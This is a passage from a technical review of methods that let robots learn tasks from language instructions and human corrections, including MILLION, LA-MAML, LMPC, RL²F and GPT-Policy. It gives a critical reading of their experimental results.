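Bing, Koch and colleagues (2022) tried this on a simulated robot arm in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Language Instructions*. According to the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), their method, MILLION, has two phases. In a short instruction phase, the policy reads the sentence into its memory. In the trial phase, it acts on its observations and the contents of that memory. The memory is a transformer, a network that can refer back to earlier inputs, so the sentence remains available throughout the attempt.

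In MILLION, Bing and colleagues use the instruction to shape how the agent interprets a task, but the agent still learns to solve it by trial and error, which relies on a reward signal. They consider that signal too little information to learn a task well. The instruction reduces what the robot has to find out from rewards, but someone must supply them wherever the robot learns from its attempts. GPL, by contrast, needs no reward on a new task.

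Bing and colleagues tested MILLION on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one type of robot arm, and report significantly higher success rates than earlier methods on both training and test tasks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the ML10 test trains a policy on 10 tasks and tests it on 5 others without identifying them, so the robot has to work out the task from experience. An instruction such as "open the drawer" identifies the task immediately. If any of the earlier methods had no instruction, part of MILLION's advantage over them would come from this extra information rather than from better learning.

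An instruction helps less on Meta-World's ML1 test, where the robot knows it has to push an object but not where. *METTA* (2026), a paper on meta-reinforcement learning, follows the usual practice of hiding the goal's coordinates in ML1 and including them in ML10. "Push the puck to the goal" doesn't give those coordinates, so the robot still has to find the goal by trial and error.

### Left, right and mirrored tasks

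A policy can fail at a new task even when the instruction is complete, if it has learned to ignore part of the instruction. Suppose every training task that involves a drawer uses the left one, and every task that involves a window uses the right one. The policy can earn full reward by responding only to the words "drawer" and "window". Its training then gives it no basis for distinguishing a request for the right drawer from a request for the left one.

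Yao, who had worked on MILLION, and colleagues (2022) addressed this by using the symmetry between tasks. Many manipulation tasks come in mirrored pairs, such as opening a left drawer and opening a right one. *Bridging Language and Action* explains that their method uses antonym rules to generate the mirrored instruction automatically, then trains MILLION's network on the original and mirrored tasks together.

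Reflection across the middle of the table changes a position (x, y, z) to (−x, y, z) and a movement (dx, dy, dz) to (−dx, dy, dz), where x is the sideways distance from the middle. If the original movements open the left drawer, the reflected ones open a right drawer in the mirrored position, provided the physics is the same on both sides. The two instructions differ only in the word "left" or "right". When both drawers are present, a policy that ignores this word can open the correct drawer in only half of the tasks, even if it handles "open" and "drawer" correctly. Training therefore pushes the policy to use a word it could previously ignore.

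*Bridging Language and Action* reports that the network learned faster and performed better with the mirrored tasks added. The gain should be largest for new tasks that mirror a training task, because the policy has already practised something very close to them.

The survey points out that hand-written symmetry rules don't always apply. Swapping "right" for "left" in an instruction to turn a screw changes the task from tightening to loosening. An antonym rule would also change "pick up the right tool" to "pick up the left tool" when the user meant the correct tool.

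### An instruction in place of a gradient step

MILLION keeps the instruction in memory. Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, use it to change the policy's weights. Their method, LA-MAML (language-adapted MAML), retains MAML's outer loop but replaces the inner gradient step with

θ′ = θ + δ f(instruction).

Here θ is the shared starting point, δ is a step size, and f turns an instruction into one number for each weight in the policy. First, a pretrained sentence encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the instruction into an embedding. An adapter network with trainable weights φ then turns the embedding into the changes to θ.

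MAML calculates its change from scored attempts at the new task. A few attempts give a noisy estimate of the right direction, and collecting more takes time. LA-MAML's change depends only on the sentence, so it is available before the agent has moved. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a set of training tasks, each with an instruction.
2. Calculate f for each instruction and add the result, multiplied by δ, to θ.
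3. Run each adapted policy on its task for K attempts, recording the states, actions and rewards.
4. Fit a value function to the attempts, and use it to estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted.
5. Calculate each task's loss, −E[log π(a | s; θ′) × advantage]. Lowering it makes actions with a positive advantage more probable.
6. Add up the losses and update θ and φ together, using an algorithm (TRPO) that limits how far the policy can change at once. Then return to step 1.

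The last step gives the words their effect. Because θ′ is a sum, the gradients for one task are

- for the starting point: ∇L(θ′)
- for the adapter: δ (∂f/∂φ)ᵀ ∇L(θ′).

Neither contains the second derivatives that MAML needs. Suppose opening the red door requires some weight to rise and opening the blue door requires it to fall. The two tasks' updates to θ then roughly cancel. The adapter receives a different embedding for each sentence, so it can learn to raise the weight for one task and lower it for the other, while whatever the tasks have in common can stay in θ.

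Steps 3 to 6 need a reward function for every training task. A new task needs only step 2, with no reward, attempts or gradient. GPL divides the work in the same way, but the developer also has to train a separate expert for each task.

### Results in seven grid worlds

Singla and colleagues tested LA-MAML in *BabyAI*, a platform for studying how agents learn to follow instructions. BabyAI has 19 levels and a synthetic language that is a subset of English. They used seven environments of rooms with objects and doors. The tasks included going to an object, picking one up and opening doors in a given order. The agent earned a reward only when it completed the task.

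In each environment, the researchers trained on some tasks and tested on others, varying the room size and the number of distracting objects. This table gives the average number of steps per attempt, where fewer is better, and the standard deviation. The "language-conditioned policy" takes the instruction as an ordinary input. The last column comes from a separate evaluation in which LA-MAML acted with θ alone.

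| Environment | LA-MAML | MAML | Language-conditioned policy | LA-MAML without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 43.6 ± 22.4 | 44.2 ± 17.3 | 73.2 ± 28.1 | 59.3 ± 24.1 |
| PickupDist | 194 ± 62 | 287 ± 78 | 358 ± 69 | 264 ± 49 |
| GoToObjDoor | 54.9 ± 22.7 | 64.4 ± 28.2 | 87.6 ± 39.5 | 83.4 ± 40.8 |
| GoToOpen | 579 ± 150 | 638 ± 138 | 659 ± 148 | 658 ± 175 |
| OpenDoor | 204 ± 75 | 561 ± 101 | 463 ± 90 | 451 ± 101 |
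| OpenDoorLoc | 136 ± 91 | 516 ± 115 | 419 ± 110 | 436 ± 133 |
| OpenDoorsOrder | 318 ± 172 | 554 ± 273 | 569 ± 268 | 621 ± 258 |

LA-MAML has the lowest average number of steps in every environment, but its lead varies widely. On OpenDoor it needed 357 fewer steps than MAML, several times the standard deviation of either method. On GoToLocal the difference was only 0.6 steps. When Singla and colleagues evaluated LA-MAML again for the last column's comparison, it averaged 44.3 on GoToLocal, slightly worse than MAML, so the two methods are level there. On GoToOpen the lead is less than half a standard deviation.

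The sparse reward may explain why doors produced the biggest differences. If MAML's first attempts never open the right door, they all score zero, and the inner gradient step gets almost no information from them. An instruction is just as informative after repeated failures. On GoToLocal, a wandering agent probably finds the target often enough for MAML to learn something from the rewards.

But the lack of an instruction explains only part of MAML's poor performance. Even with its instruction removed, LA-MAML beat the fully adapted MAML on OpenDoor (451 steps to 561), OpenDoorLoc and PickupDist. MAML seems to have trained badly in these environments. A variant that adapts only the last layer of the network did little better.

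The averages also combine successful attempts with failed ones, which end when the agent reaches a maximum number of steps. MAML's average of 561 steps could mean it usually succeeded slowly or usually failed. Singla and colleagues don't report success rates, so it isn't clear how often a user would get what they asked for. This is most worrying for GoToOpen, where all the methods averaged more than 570 steps.

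LA-MAML also trained faster than MAML. Summed over the seven environments, one iteration took about 89 seconds for LA-MAML and 163 for MAML, which has to run attempts both before and after its inner step. Some of the difference may be because LA-MAML finishes its tasks sooner, and shorter attempts take less time to simulate. The language-conditioned policy was faster than LA-MAML in two environments, including GoToLocal, where an iteration took 2.5 seconds compared with LA-MAML's 5.3.

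### What the instruction contributes

Removing the instruction made LA-MAML worse on every task and more than doubled its average on OpenDoor. Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that the language component carries information about the task. It probably does, but removing the instruction also removes the offset that the outer loop always trained together with θ, and θ was never meant to work as a policy alone. A better test would be to give the agent an instruction for a different door. If it then went to that door, the instruction would clearly be directing it.

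The comparison with the language-conditioned policy is fairer than the one with MAML, because both methods receive the instruction. LA-MAML did better in all seven environments, and the researchers conclude that language is insufficient without meta-learning. There is another possible explanation, which is that LA-MAML gives the sentence more control over the network. Suppose a simple policy joins the sentence's embedding e to the state s. Its first layer then calculates

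W s + U e + b,

where W, U and b are learned weights. Changing the sentence changes only U e, which has the same effect as changing the constant b. The way the layer responds to the state, W, stays the same for every task. LA-MAML can change W as well, and the weights of every later layer. A language-conditioned policy with the same freedom, trained on the same tasks for the same number of attempts, would show whether anything else about the method matters.

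All the instructions follow templates that reliably name the relevant object, colour or place. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test LA-MAML on language that is incomplete, noisy or less structured. The pretrained encoder may help with new wording, since sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. But instructions that require different behaviour can also get similar embeddings, such as "open the left door" and "open the right door". The adapter has to learn from rewards to turn this small difference in the embedding into a large difference in the weights.

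People also describe the same task in many ways. *Bridging Language and Action* describes one approach to this problem, a system called TALAR, which translates free-form text into a small set of fixed task descriptions and trains the policy only on those. This simplifies what the policy has to learn, but the translator needs its own carefully prepared dataset.

The small grid worlds also limit how well these results apply to robots. A grid-world agent chooses among a few discrete actions, so once it knows which door to open, it mostly has to find a route. A robot that knows which drawer to open must still work out how to grip the handle and how hard to pull, which the instruction doesn't specify. MILLION and the symmetry method controlled a simulated arm, so their results are more relevant to robots, although they still relied on trial and error.

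### Is it meta-learning?

Researchers use different names for systems that adapt to a new task from a written instruction. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (2025) describes a system that learns from stored data on many tasks and matches written descriptions to embeddings of behaviour. It can then act on a new instruction without any practice, and the paper calls this offline meta-reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks*, Arora (2025) uses short task descriptions to select or blend several smaller policies. This system can also handle new descriptions and new combinations of tasks, at least when it combines fixed expert policies, but Arora calls it multi-task learning. Both papers report tests on Meta-World.

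LA-MAML can reasonably be called meta-learning. It trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from very little information, in this case one sentence. As in MAML, it produces separate weights θ′ for each task, and the outer loop evaluates θ by how well those adapted weights perform. This structure doesn't require the information about a task to come from the robot's own attempts. One-shot imitation with MAML, an accepted form of meta-learning, uses a demonstration instead.

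The case against starts from the formula. LA-MAML's outer loop minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ(π with weights θ + δ f(instruction i)).

Since θ, δ and f are the same for every task, this expression describes a single policy that takes a state and an instruction and returns an action, π(a | s, instruction). Training it to do well on average across the tasks is multi-task instruction following. Calling part of the calculation an inner loop doesn't change what the system can do. Meta-World's meta-learning tests withhold the task's identity so that the robot has to discover it, and in 2026 *METTA* still treats such discovery across several attempts as something to test.

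The second argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where adaptation is usually meant to use experience of the new task. MAML, RL² and GPL can all use a first attempt to do better on a second, and MILLION can also continue by trial and error. LA-MAML has the outer structure of meta-learning, but on a new task it follows an instruction and learns nothing from the result. A demonstration contains evidence about how to perform the new task, while the instruction only selects from what the policy learned in training.

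Users see the difference after the robot first fails, because repeating the instruction gives exactly the same θ′. The next attempt differs from the last only by chance or because the objects have moved. The user can reword the instruction, but LA-MAML has no record of the failed attempt, so a correction such as "Not that door, the one behind you" would have to work as a complete description of the task.

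## Language models trained on people's teaching sessions with robots

A computer program wrote the corrections for GPL, whereas people wrote them for *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024). Liang, Xia and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 35 users teach robots by typing messages, then trained a language model on the conversations so that later users could teach it with fewer corrections. They called the method Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC). The paper's scores are for PaLM 2-S, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that newer models have since overtaken.

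### From a message to a movement

The text that language models learn from contains many descriptions of standing up, but few of the motor commands that make a robot do it. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, therefore had GPT-4 write reward functions instead of commands. Their rewards have the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ n( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) ).

Each rᵢ is the gap between what the robot is doing and what the user wants, such as the height of its body minus a target height ψᵢ. The function n turns the gap into a penalty that is lowest when the gap is zero, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that penalty counts. Engineers write the formulas for the gaps in advance. The language model chooses which formulas to use and fills in the targets and weights.

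A planner then turns the reward into movement through *model predictive control*. It uses a simulator to search for the sequence of actions that would earn the most reward over the next short period. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner searches again from the new state. The planner can follow a new reward immediately, without the round of reinforcement learning that Eureka needs for each one. Yu and colleagues' system reliably solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system whose language model could only combine ready-made skills.

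LMPC uses the same planner. For each robot, the model's input describes the robot, lists the functions it may call and includes one or two example conversations. If a user asks for the apple to go to the left, the reply might look like this (simplified from one of those examples):

```python
# Keep the gripper at the apple and move the apple 20 cm left.
minimize_l2_distance("gripper", "apple")
x, y, z = get_object_position("apple")
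set_object_position_target("apple", (x, y + 0.2, z))
```

The first function call penalises the distance from the gripper to the apple, and the last penalises the distance from the apple to its target. The block-pushing reward that the Berkeley researchers wrote by hand has the same structure. If the user types "A bit more to the left", the model increases the sideways shift. The model is instructed to rewrite the whole program each time, so that earlier corrections stay in force. In an example with a four-legged robot, "Stand a bit taller" raises the target height of the body from 0.3 to 0.4 metres. The user never has to choose a number, and can send another message if the model chose badly.

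Programs can also apply rewards in sequence. To pass an apple between two arms, the program rewards the first arm for lifting it, waits until the apple is 25 cm up, then rewards bringing it to the second gripper. Setting the weight on the first gripper's term to zero makes that gripper let go.

Unlike GPL's policy, the language model receives only the messages and its own earlier code, with no images or record of the robot's movements. This is enough to interpret "a bit more to the left", because the code contains the previous target. But if the robot drops the apple, the model has no evidence of it unless the user mentions it.

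### Learning within a session and between sessions

Within a session, the model learns in context, and each reply can draw on the whole conversation so far. The next session starts without that conversation. Liang and colleagues added a slower kind of learning, *fine-tuning*, which trains the weights further on saved sessions with people. In-context learning and fine-tuning are the two loops of meta-learning.

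They call the quantity they want to improve *teachability*, and measure it by the average number of messages n that a user sends before the robot succeeds. If n = 1, the first instruction was enough. The main version of their method, LMPC-Rollouts, works as follows:

1. People teach the original model, and label each session a success or a failure.
2. The researchers keep the successful sessions and use a larger model to reword the users' messages in five ways.
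3. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the rest of a conversation from any point in it, including the user's later messages and the code that finally worked.
4. In a new session, the model writes eight possible continuations after each message from the user.
5. The system picks the continuation that reaches success in the fewest turns, a turn being one message and one reply. If none of the eight reaches an end, it picks one at random.
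6. The user receives only the first reply from that continuation. After their next message, steps 4 to 6 repeat.

Step 2 discards the failed sessions, but a successful session often contains a wrong reply, the message that corrected it and the revised code. These exchanges give the model examples of what people mean by their corrections.

Steps 4 to 6 apply model predictive control to the conversation. For example, a user might ask the four-legged robot to turn around. In one predicted continuation, the code makes the robot turn slowly, and the user asks for more speed before being satisfied. In another, the code makes the robot turn faster, and the user is satisfied immediately. The system sends the code for the faster turn. If the real user says the turn is too fast, the system replaces the predicted reply with that message when it plans again.

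Because the model has trained only on successes, every continuation it generates ends in success. The predicted number of turns therefore indicates how quickly a reply could lead to success, but not how likely it is to do so, and the search could choose a risky reply over a dependable one. Liang and colleagues also tried training on failed sessions, which should in principle let the model predict failures and avoid them, but success on unseen tasks fell by 14 percentage points. They suspect that too many of the eight continuations then ended in failure and were of no use to the search.

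A variant called LMPC-Skip learns to produce the final, successful code from the conversation so far, without predicting the messages in between. It gives one reply and does no search.

### The trial with 35 users

The users taught 78 tasks to five types of robot: a four-legged robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, a two-armed tabletop robot, a pair of industrial arms without hands, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The system assigned a random robot and task to each session. The user typed whatever they liked, watched the result in simulation and could send up to seven messages. The median turn took 56 seconds, and users spent most of that time watching the robot.

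The first round of teaching produced 299 successful sessions for training. The users completed about 350 sessions a day, at four or five minutes each. If this round took two days, as the researchers' collections usually did, it used roughly 55 hours of people's time. GPL would have needed about 142 hours of human corrections for its rooms environment alone. LMPC could be trained with less human time because PaLM 2 was already good at English and programming.

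None of the users was a researcher or engineer, and none knew the underlying models or the robot code. But 15 of the 29 who gave their background described it as technical, and all the users had practice sessions before the study began. They were closer to trained beginners than to people using a robot at home for the first time.

Each session used a randomly chosen model, and the user didn't know which. Liang and colleagues also checked whether people had simply become better teachers over time. Between the first and second halves of the study, the average user's success rate with the original model fell by only 0.6 points.

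### Results on unseen tasks

Of the 78 tasks, 51 were for training and 27 for testing. These are the results on the 27 unseen tasks:

| Model | Success rate | Solved by the first reply | Solved after corrections | Average turns in successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2-S | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| PaLM 2-S with retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
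| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

The retrieval system looks up five saved sessions with the same robot and similar first instructions, then adds each session's first instruction and final code to the model's input. It does not change the model's weights.

LMPC-Skip was best at following an instruction, and LMPC-Rollouts was best at using corrections. Among the sessions that the first reply didn't solve, users eventually succeeded in 27% with the original model (21.9 out of 82.5), 33% with retrieval, 31% with LMPC-Skip and 48% with LMPC-Rollouts. A model with good first replies leaves mostly hard sessions for later replies to solve, which makes LMPC-Rollouts' lead over the original model more impressive. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first reply and LMPC-Rollouts after that.

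Each model had a median of four sessions per task, or about 100 sessions on the unseen tasks, so the difference between two models' success rates on those tasks has a standard error of roughly seven points. LMPC-Rollouts' 27-point lead over the original model is about four times that standard error, but its 7-point lead over LMPC-Skip could easily be chance. On the training tasks, LMPC-Skip had the higher success rate, 56.0% to 51.9%.

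Some of the improvement came from writing less invalid code, which has little to do with learning from feedback. Invalid code appeared in 17.4% of sessions with the original model, 7.8% with LMPC-Rollouts and 6.4% with retrieval. But with retrieval, the model ignored the user's feedback more often, in 19.8% of sessions, compared with 16.8% for the original model and 11.3% for LMPC-Rollouts. A language model sorted the failures into these categories, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that fine-tuning on whole conversations taught the model something about responding to corrections that it didn't get from retrieved examples of finished code.

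Fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. The original model succeeded at least once on 22 of the 27 unseen tasks, and LMPC-Rollouts on 24. Several unseen tasks closely resembled training tasks. For example, the four-legged robot's training tasks included a high-five with its right paw, and its test tasks included one with its left.

### What a count of turns leaves out

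The count that fell from 2.4 to 1.9 includes the user's first instruction, although Liang and colleagues describe the fall as a reduction in corrections. A successful session therefore needed an average of 1.4 corrections with the original model and 0.9 with LMPC-Rollouts. Much of that drop comes from sessions that needed no correction. Among successful sessions with at least one correction, the average number of corrections fell from about 2.5 to about 1.9.

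The count also leaves out failed sessions, which can make a better model look worse. If a model starts to solve hard tasks after five or six messages, those sessions enter the average and raise it. Counting every failed session as seven turns, the maximum, avoids this. The averages on unseen tasks are then 5.2 for the original model, 4.4 with retrieval, 3.8 for LMPC-Skip and 3.6 for LMPC-Rollouts, which reverses the order of the two LMPC versions.

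Turns also vary in effort. The median turn took 97 seconds with the arm and three-fingered hand, compared with 41 seconds with the four-legged robot. Some systems also have users do the work at a different time. In *ProVox* (2025), users teach a robot their preferred behaviours before a shared task begins, so a count of corrections during the task would miss all of that teaching.

### Learning from the best teachers

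Some users taught the robots better than others, and Liang and colleagues used this difference to train the model. They scored each user by their success on the training tasks, weighting each task by how often users failed it, so a task with an 80% failure rate counted four times as much as one with a 20% failure rate. In the training data, they labelled the ten best users' sessions "top-user" and gave each other user a personal label. In new sessions, the model always received the "top-user" label, whoever was typing, so it predicted how the conversation would go with a good teacher and chose its replies based on that prediction.

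These ten users had taught only 11 of the training tasks and supplied about 11% of the data. Even so, without the labels, LMPC-Rollouts lost 10.5 points on unseen tasks and LMPC-Skip lost 26.1. Training on the top users' sessions alone was also worse, by 21.7 and 13.6 points respectively. The models apparently needed everyone's sessions to learn the range of tasks, and the labels to learn which style to follow. The researchers ran these comparisons on only two of the robots.

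GPT-4 classified the top users' messages as kinder and, surprisingly, less likely to give exact numbers. Many of these users said they began with a simple instruction and added detail only if the robot got it wrong. One compared it to talking to a toddler who knows words from a university physics textbook, such as "yaw" and "pitch". Liang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. LMPC-Rollouts also helped top users more, with an improvement of 26.3 points compared with 18.9 for the rest.

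### Unfamiliar robots and real ones

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on sessions with three of the robots and tested it on the pair of industrial arms and the three-fingered hand. For these, the model had only the descriptions and function lists in its input. Its success rate was 31.5 points higher than the original model's with LMPC-Rollouts and 18.6 points higher with LMPC-Skip. This is the best evidence that the model had learned something general about being taught, since it couldn't directly reuse code for the new robots. Its earlier training did sometimes cause errors, and it occasionally called functions that belonged to a different robot.

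The trial on real hardware was much smaller. Users taught eight tasks, five of them unseen, with four or five sessions per task for each model. The average success rate was 53.8% with the original model (19 of 35 sessions) and 75% with LMPC-Rollouts (26 of 35). Six of the seven extra successes came from hopping and trotting by the four-legged robot. Successful sessions took 2.9 turns on average with both models, so there was no sign of faster teaching.

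Code that worked in simulation often failed on the real robots for physical reasons. LMPC-Rollouts knocked over a drink can in every simulated session but in only 20% of the real ones, because the real arm moved too slowly. Hopping while turning succeeded 100% of the time in simulation but only 25% of the time on the real robot, which tended to trip after a few hops.

Running the planner on real robots also took extra engineering. For the wheeled robot, a vision system rebuilt the scene in the simulator out of simple shapes, the planner worked out a path there, and the arm followed it without reacting to changes. The four-legged robot needs faster control, so the researchers trained a policy to copy the planner for any setting of the reward. They used DAgger for this after behaviour cloning alone had failed. The language model's training included no sessions with real robots.

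### Who decides what counts as success

Users judged success themselves by watching the robot. This suits a system meant to satisfy its user, and it avoids the hand-written success test that Eureka needs. But two people can disagree about whether a robot has "hopped", and a tired user may accept a poor attempt. Since the comparison was blind, leniency should have raised all the scores about equally, so the 27-point difference is more trustworthy than the 66.3% figure. The users' judgments also determined which sessions went into training, so the model could learn to repeat faults that users overlooked.

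Someone else can check such judgements. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people revised a robot's plan for cleaning a tray and rated how well each change matched their request. The experimenter then reviewed every request and the resulting plan to look for causes of dissatisfaction.

A second limit is that engineers make the parts of the reward by hand. The four-legged robot's list of functions covers the height and tilt of its body, the position of each foot and the rhythm of its steps. It can also reward bringing the robot's head close to the door handle or either of two drawer handles, but no other object. If a user wants the robot to touch a ball, corrections can't achieve this until an engineer adds the ball to the list. The existing parts may also leave out something that matters. The reward for the three-fingered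 hand didn't require steady contact, and the planner sometimes flicked or juggled objects into position, though a user would see this within a minute or two and could object.

Later work tries to make these parts easier to change. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a correction add a missing feature to the reward, broaden one that is too specific, or remove an irrelevant one, but it still learns the reward from demonstrations. *Language Movement Primitives* (2026) uses no reward. Instead, a model that interprets images and text sets the parameters of general-purpose movement curves. On 31 real tasks, this method succeeded 54% of the time before any feedback, compared with 35% for the best alternative, and its lead grew to 30 percentage points with up to three rounds of feedback.

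Liang and colleagues also report that the planner needed about 128 processor cores to respond at a comfortable speed, and that the three-fingered hand still ran at only 15% of real time. The method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there are no successful sessions to train on. The slow loop of fine-tuning helped only in the first round. After a second round, on sessions with the improved models, success on unseen tasks was 1.9 points lower for LMPC-Rollouts and 4.7 points lower for LMPC-Skip. Those changes are small enough to be noise, but they don't support the hope that the model would keep improving as people used it.

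### Keeping corrections without fine-tuning

Several newer systems save corrections as text or code for a stronger model to read. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs for a real robot arm. When a user corrects the robot, the system turns the correction into a short written rule or a piece of code, adds it to a library, and includes the whole library in the model's input for every later task. It also gives the model a log of how the last program ran, so the model has some evidence of the failure besides the user's message.

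Six participants taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then a box upright on a shelf. The system needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library. With a library from the participant's own earlier session, it needed 0.83, and three of the six participants gave none. When tested on the box task without corrections, the robot succeeded for none of the six participants with an empty library and for four with a library of their lessons from the cup task.

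The two failures show another problem with treating few corrections as a good sign. Both came from participants who had given only one correction on the cup task. The software that chooses grasps is erratic, and if a grasp happened to work the first time, the participant had no reason to comment, so the library gained no rule for handling a bad grasp in the second session.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the corrections had to come from a person. On eight tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts after up to five corrections from an expert, but only 38% when a model that interprets images wrote the corrections. The expert could see, for example, that the gripper was releasing an object too far above the surface because of a depth camera error. The study had six participants and one expert, far fewer teachers than Liang and colleagues had, but all of the teaching took place on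 a real robot.

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Chen et al., 2026) stores users' corrections and the code that worked in a library, and retrieves both for new tasks. It reports more success on the first attempt than systems that retrieve only the corrections. Fine-tuning outperformed retrieval in 2024, but that retrieval system saved only first instructions and final code, and PaLM 2-S was much worse at understanding its input than newer models. The 2026 paper doesn't compare its library with a model fine-tuned on the same corrections, so it's uncertain whether fine-tuning would still add much.

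One result suggests that training on teaching sessions can make a robot more reliable. In *WCM*, Chen and Zhou (2026) had a user talk a cheap wheeled robot through taking a screwdriver to a drawer, a task it couldn't do reliably before. The robot succeeded 69% of the time using the saved lesson, and 82% after fine-tuning on cleaned-up records of the teaching and of its own attempts. The study tested only one task, the training mixed two kinds of data, and the company that owns the system paid for the work.

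## General language models that control robots and learn from context

LMPC learned to use corrections by training on people's teaching sessions. Newer general models can hold a conversation, interpret images and write code, so they might be able to learn from a user's corrections without that training. If so, the meta-training behind GPL and LMPC would be unnecessary. Several groups tested parts of this idea in 2026. One trained models to use hints on mathematics problems, and the others put general models in control of robots.

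### Practising with hints

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, treat learning from feedback as a skill that a model can practise. Their Google DeepMind method, RL²F (reinforcement learning with language feedback), turns problems with checkable answers into lessons:

1. A student model attempts a problem.
2. If the answer is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the lesson ends.
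3. If it is wrong, a teacher model that has the correct solution, or the test results for a programming problem, writes a hint without giving the answer away.
4. The student tries again, with the whole conversation in its input. If it is still wrong after the last permitted turn, the reward is 0.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely.

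The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from having the answer. GPL's correction program had the same advantage, but GPL also needed an expert action for every state, while RL²F needs only a check of the final answer. As in RL², slow reinforcement learning trains a faster kind of learning that leaves the weights unchanged. In about 0.3% of cases, Klissarov and colleagues found signs that the teacher had given away the solution.

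Before training anything, the researchers gave hints to three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on four sets of hard problems. All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generally did better than the two smaller Gemini models. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do, but the way they failed is still informative. For example, after receiving a specific correction to its work on a differential equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave exactly the same wrong answer.

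Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics lessons. With hints, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on separate applied mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer and gives no hints, helped only slightly. The skill also transferred to other subjects. When a teacher gave hints, the model's score rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles and from 33% to 37% on competitive programming. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no average gain on these tests.

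The most relevant result for robots is on maze navigation, where the model's score rose from 75.0 to 87.5 after training on mathematics alone. However, the model had no teacher in the maze, so the improvement must have come from better use of what it observed there or from some more general benefit of the training. The result doesn't show that the model would follow a person's directions better. Across the ten tests without a teacher, including the maze, scores rose by about 5 points on average but fell on two, one of which was code editing. None of the experiments used a robot.

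In another version, the student also learned to predict the teacher's hints. It could then criticise its own answers without having the solution, and did better than with a teacher's help. A robot with this ability would need fewer corrections from people, but mathematics may be an easy case for self-criticism. When Chen and colleagues had a model write corrections for a real robot arm, the corrections worked much less well than an expert's. The hints in RL²F come from a teacher with the right answer, so the student gets little practice at rejecting bad advice. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user says.

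### How context becomes movement

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of real robots without training it for the job. Their system, GPT-Policy, can give the model a demonstration, a picture of the goal or a record of earlier events. With a demonstration, it works like this:

1. Software prepares a short series of images from the recording, with times and sometimes brief annotations. For picking up a towel, there were eight. If the demonstrator was operating a robot, the system can add the recorded gripper positions and commands.
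2. Astra receives the instruction, these images, the current camera views, the robot's measured position and the result of its last action.
3. It replies with one request, such as a new position and orientation for the gripper, and a note explaining the purpose of the move.
4. Conventional software plans a straight path from the current position p₀ to the requested one p₁, using p(s) = (1 − s)p₀ + s p₁ as s goes from 0 to 1. It calculates the joint angles for points along the path and, on two of the three robot types, rejects the move if they would miss by more than 2 mm or about 1°.
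5. The arm moves, and Astra gets new images and measurements for its next decision.

Astra uses the recorded demonstration as a guide to the order of steps and how to hold things, but it has to locate the towel and choose new positions instead of replaying the recording. The path planner does not check for collisions, and the researchers repeatedly saw the robot's two arms hit each other.

They tested four tasks with and without a demonstration, making three attempts in each condition. The numbers of decisions and minutes below are averages that include failed attempts.

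| Task | Demonstration | Successes | Decisions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | None | 0 of 3 | 96 | 24.6 |
| | Video of a person | 2 of 3 | 77 | 18.9 |
| Pick up a notebook | None | 0 of 3 | 94 | 24.6 |
| | Video of a person | 2 of 3 | 67 | 16.1 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | None | 0 of 3 | 71 | 16.1 |
| | Video of a robot | 2 of 3 | 74 | 15.2 |
| | Video and recorded actions | 3 of 3 | 55 | 17.9 |
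| Remove and reinsert a plug | None | 0 of 3 | 24 | 5.3 |
| | Video of a robot | 0 of 3 | 34 | 7.9 |
| | Video and recorded actions | 2 of 3 or 0 of 3 | 48 | 10.8 |

The last row has two figures because the paper contradicts itself. Its table of results gives two successes, and its text gives none.

Demonstrations probably helped on these tasks, although three attempts per condition is very few. If the towel video had no effect and two of the six attempts succeeded by luck, both successes would fall in the video group one time in five. The towel, the notebook and the bottle cap all had this split, and the chance of that happening by luck is (1/5)³, or less than 1%. The evidence that recorded actions add anything to the video is much weaker, since it consists of one extra success with the bottle and a disputed result with the plug.

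Cheng and colleagues also report six tasks with other kinds of context: goal images, the robot's own history, and interaction with a person, who made moves in noughts and crosses or pointed at a piece of fruit. Astra succeeded in all 18 attempts. The paper reports no success rates for the same tasks without the extra context, so it's unclear how much the context contributed. The robot had a written instruction throughout, but none of these tests measured the effect of written or spoken corrections.

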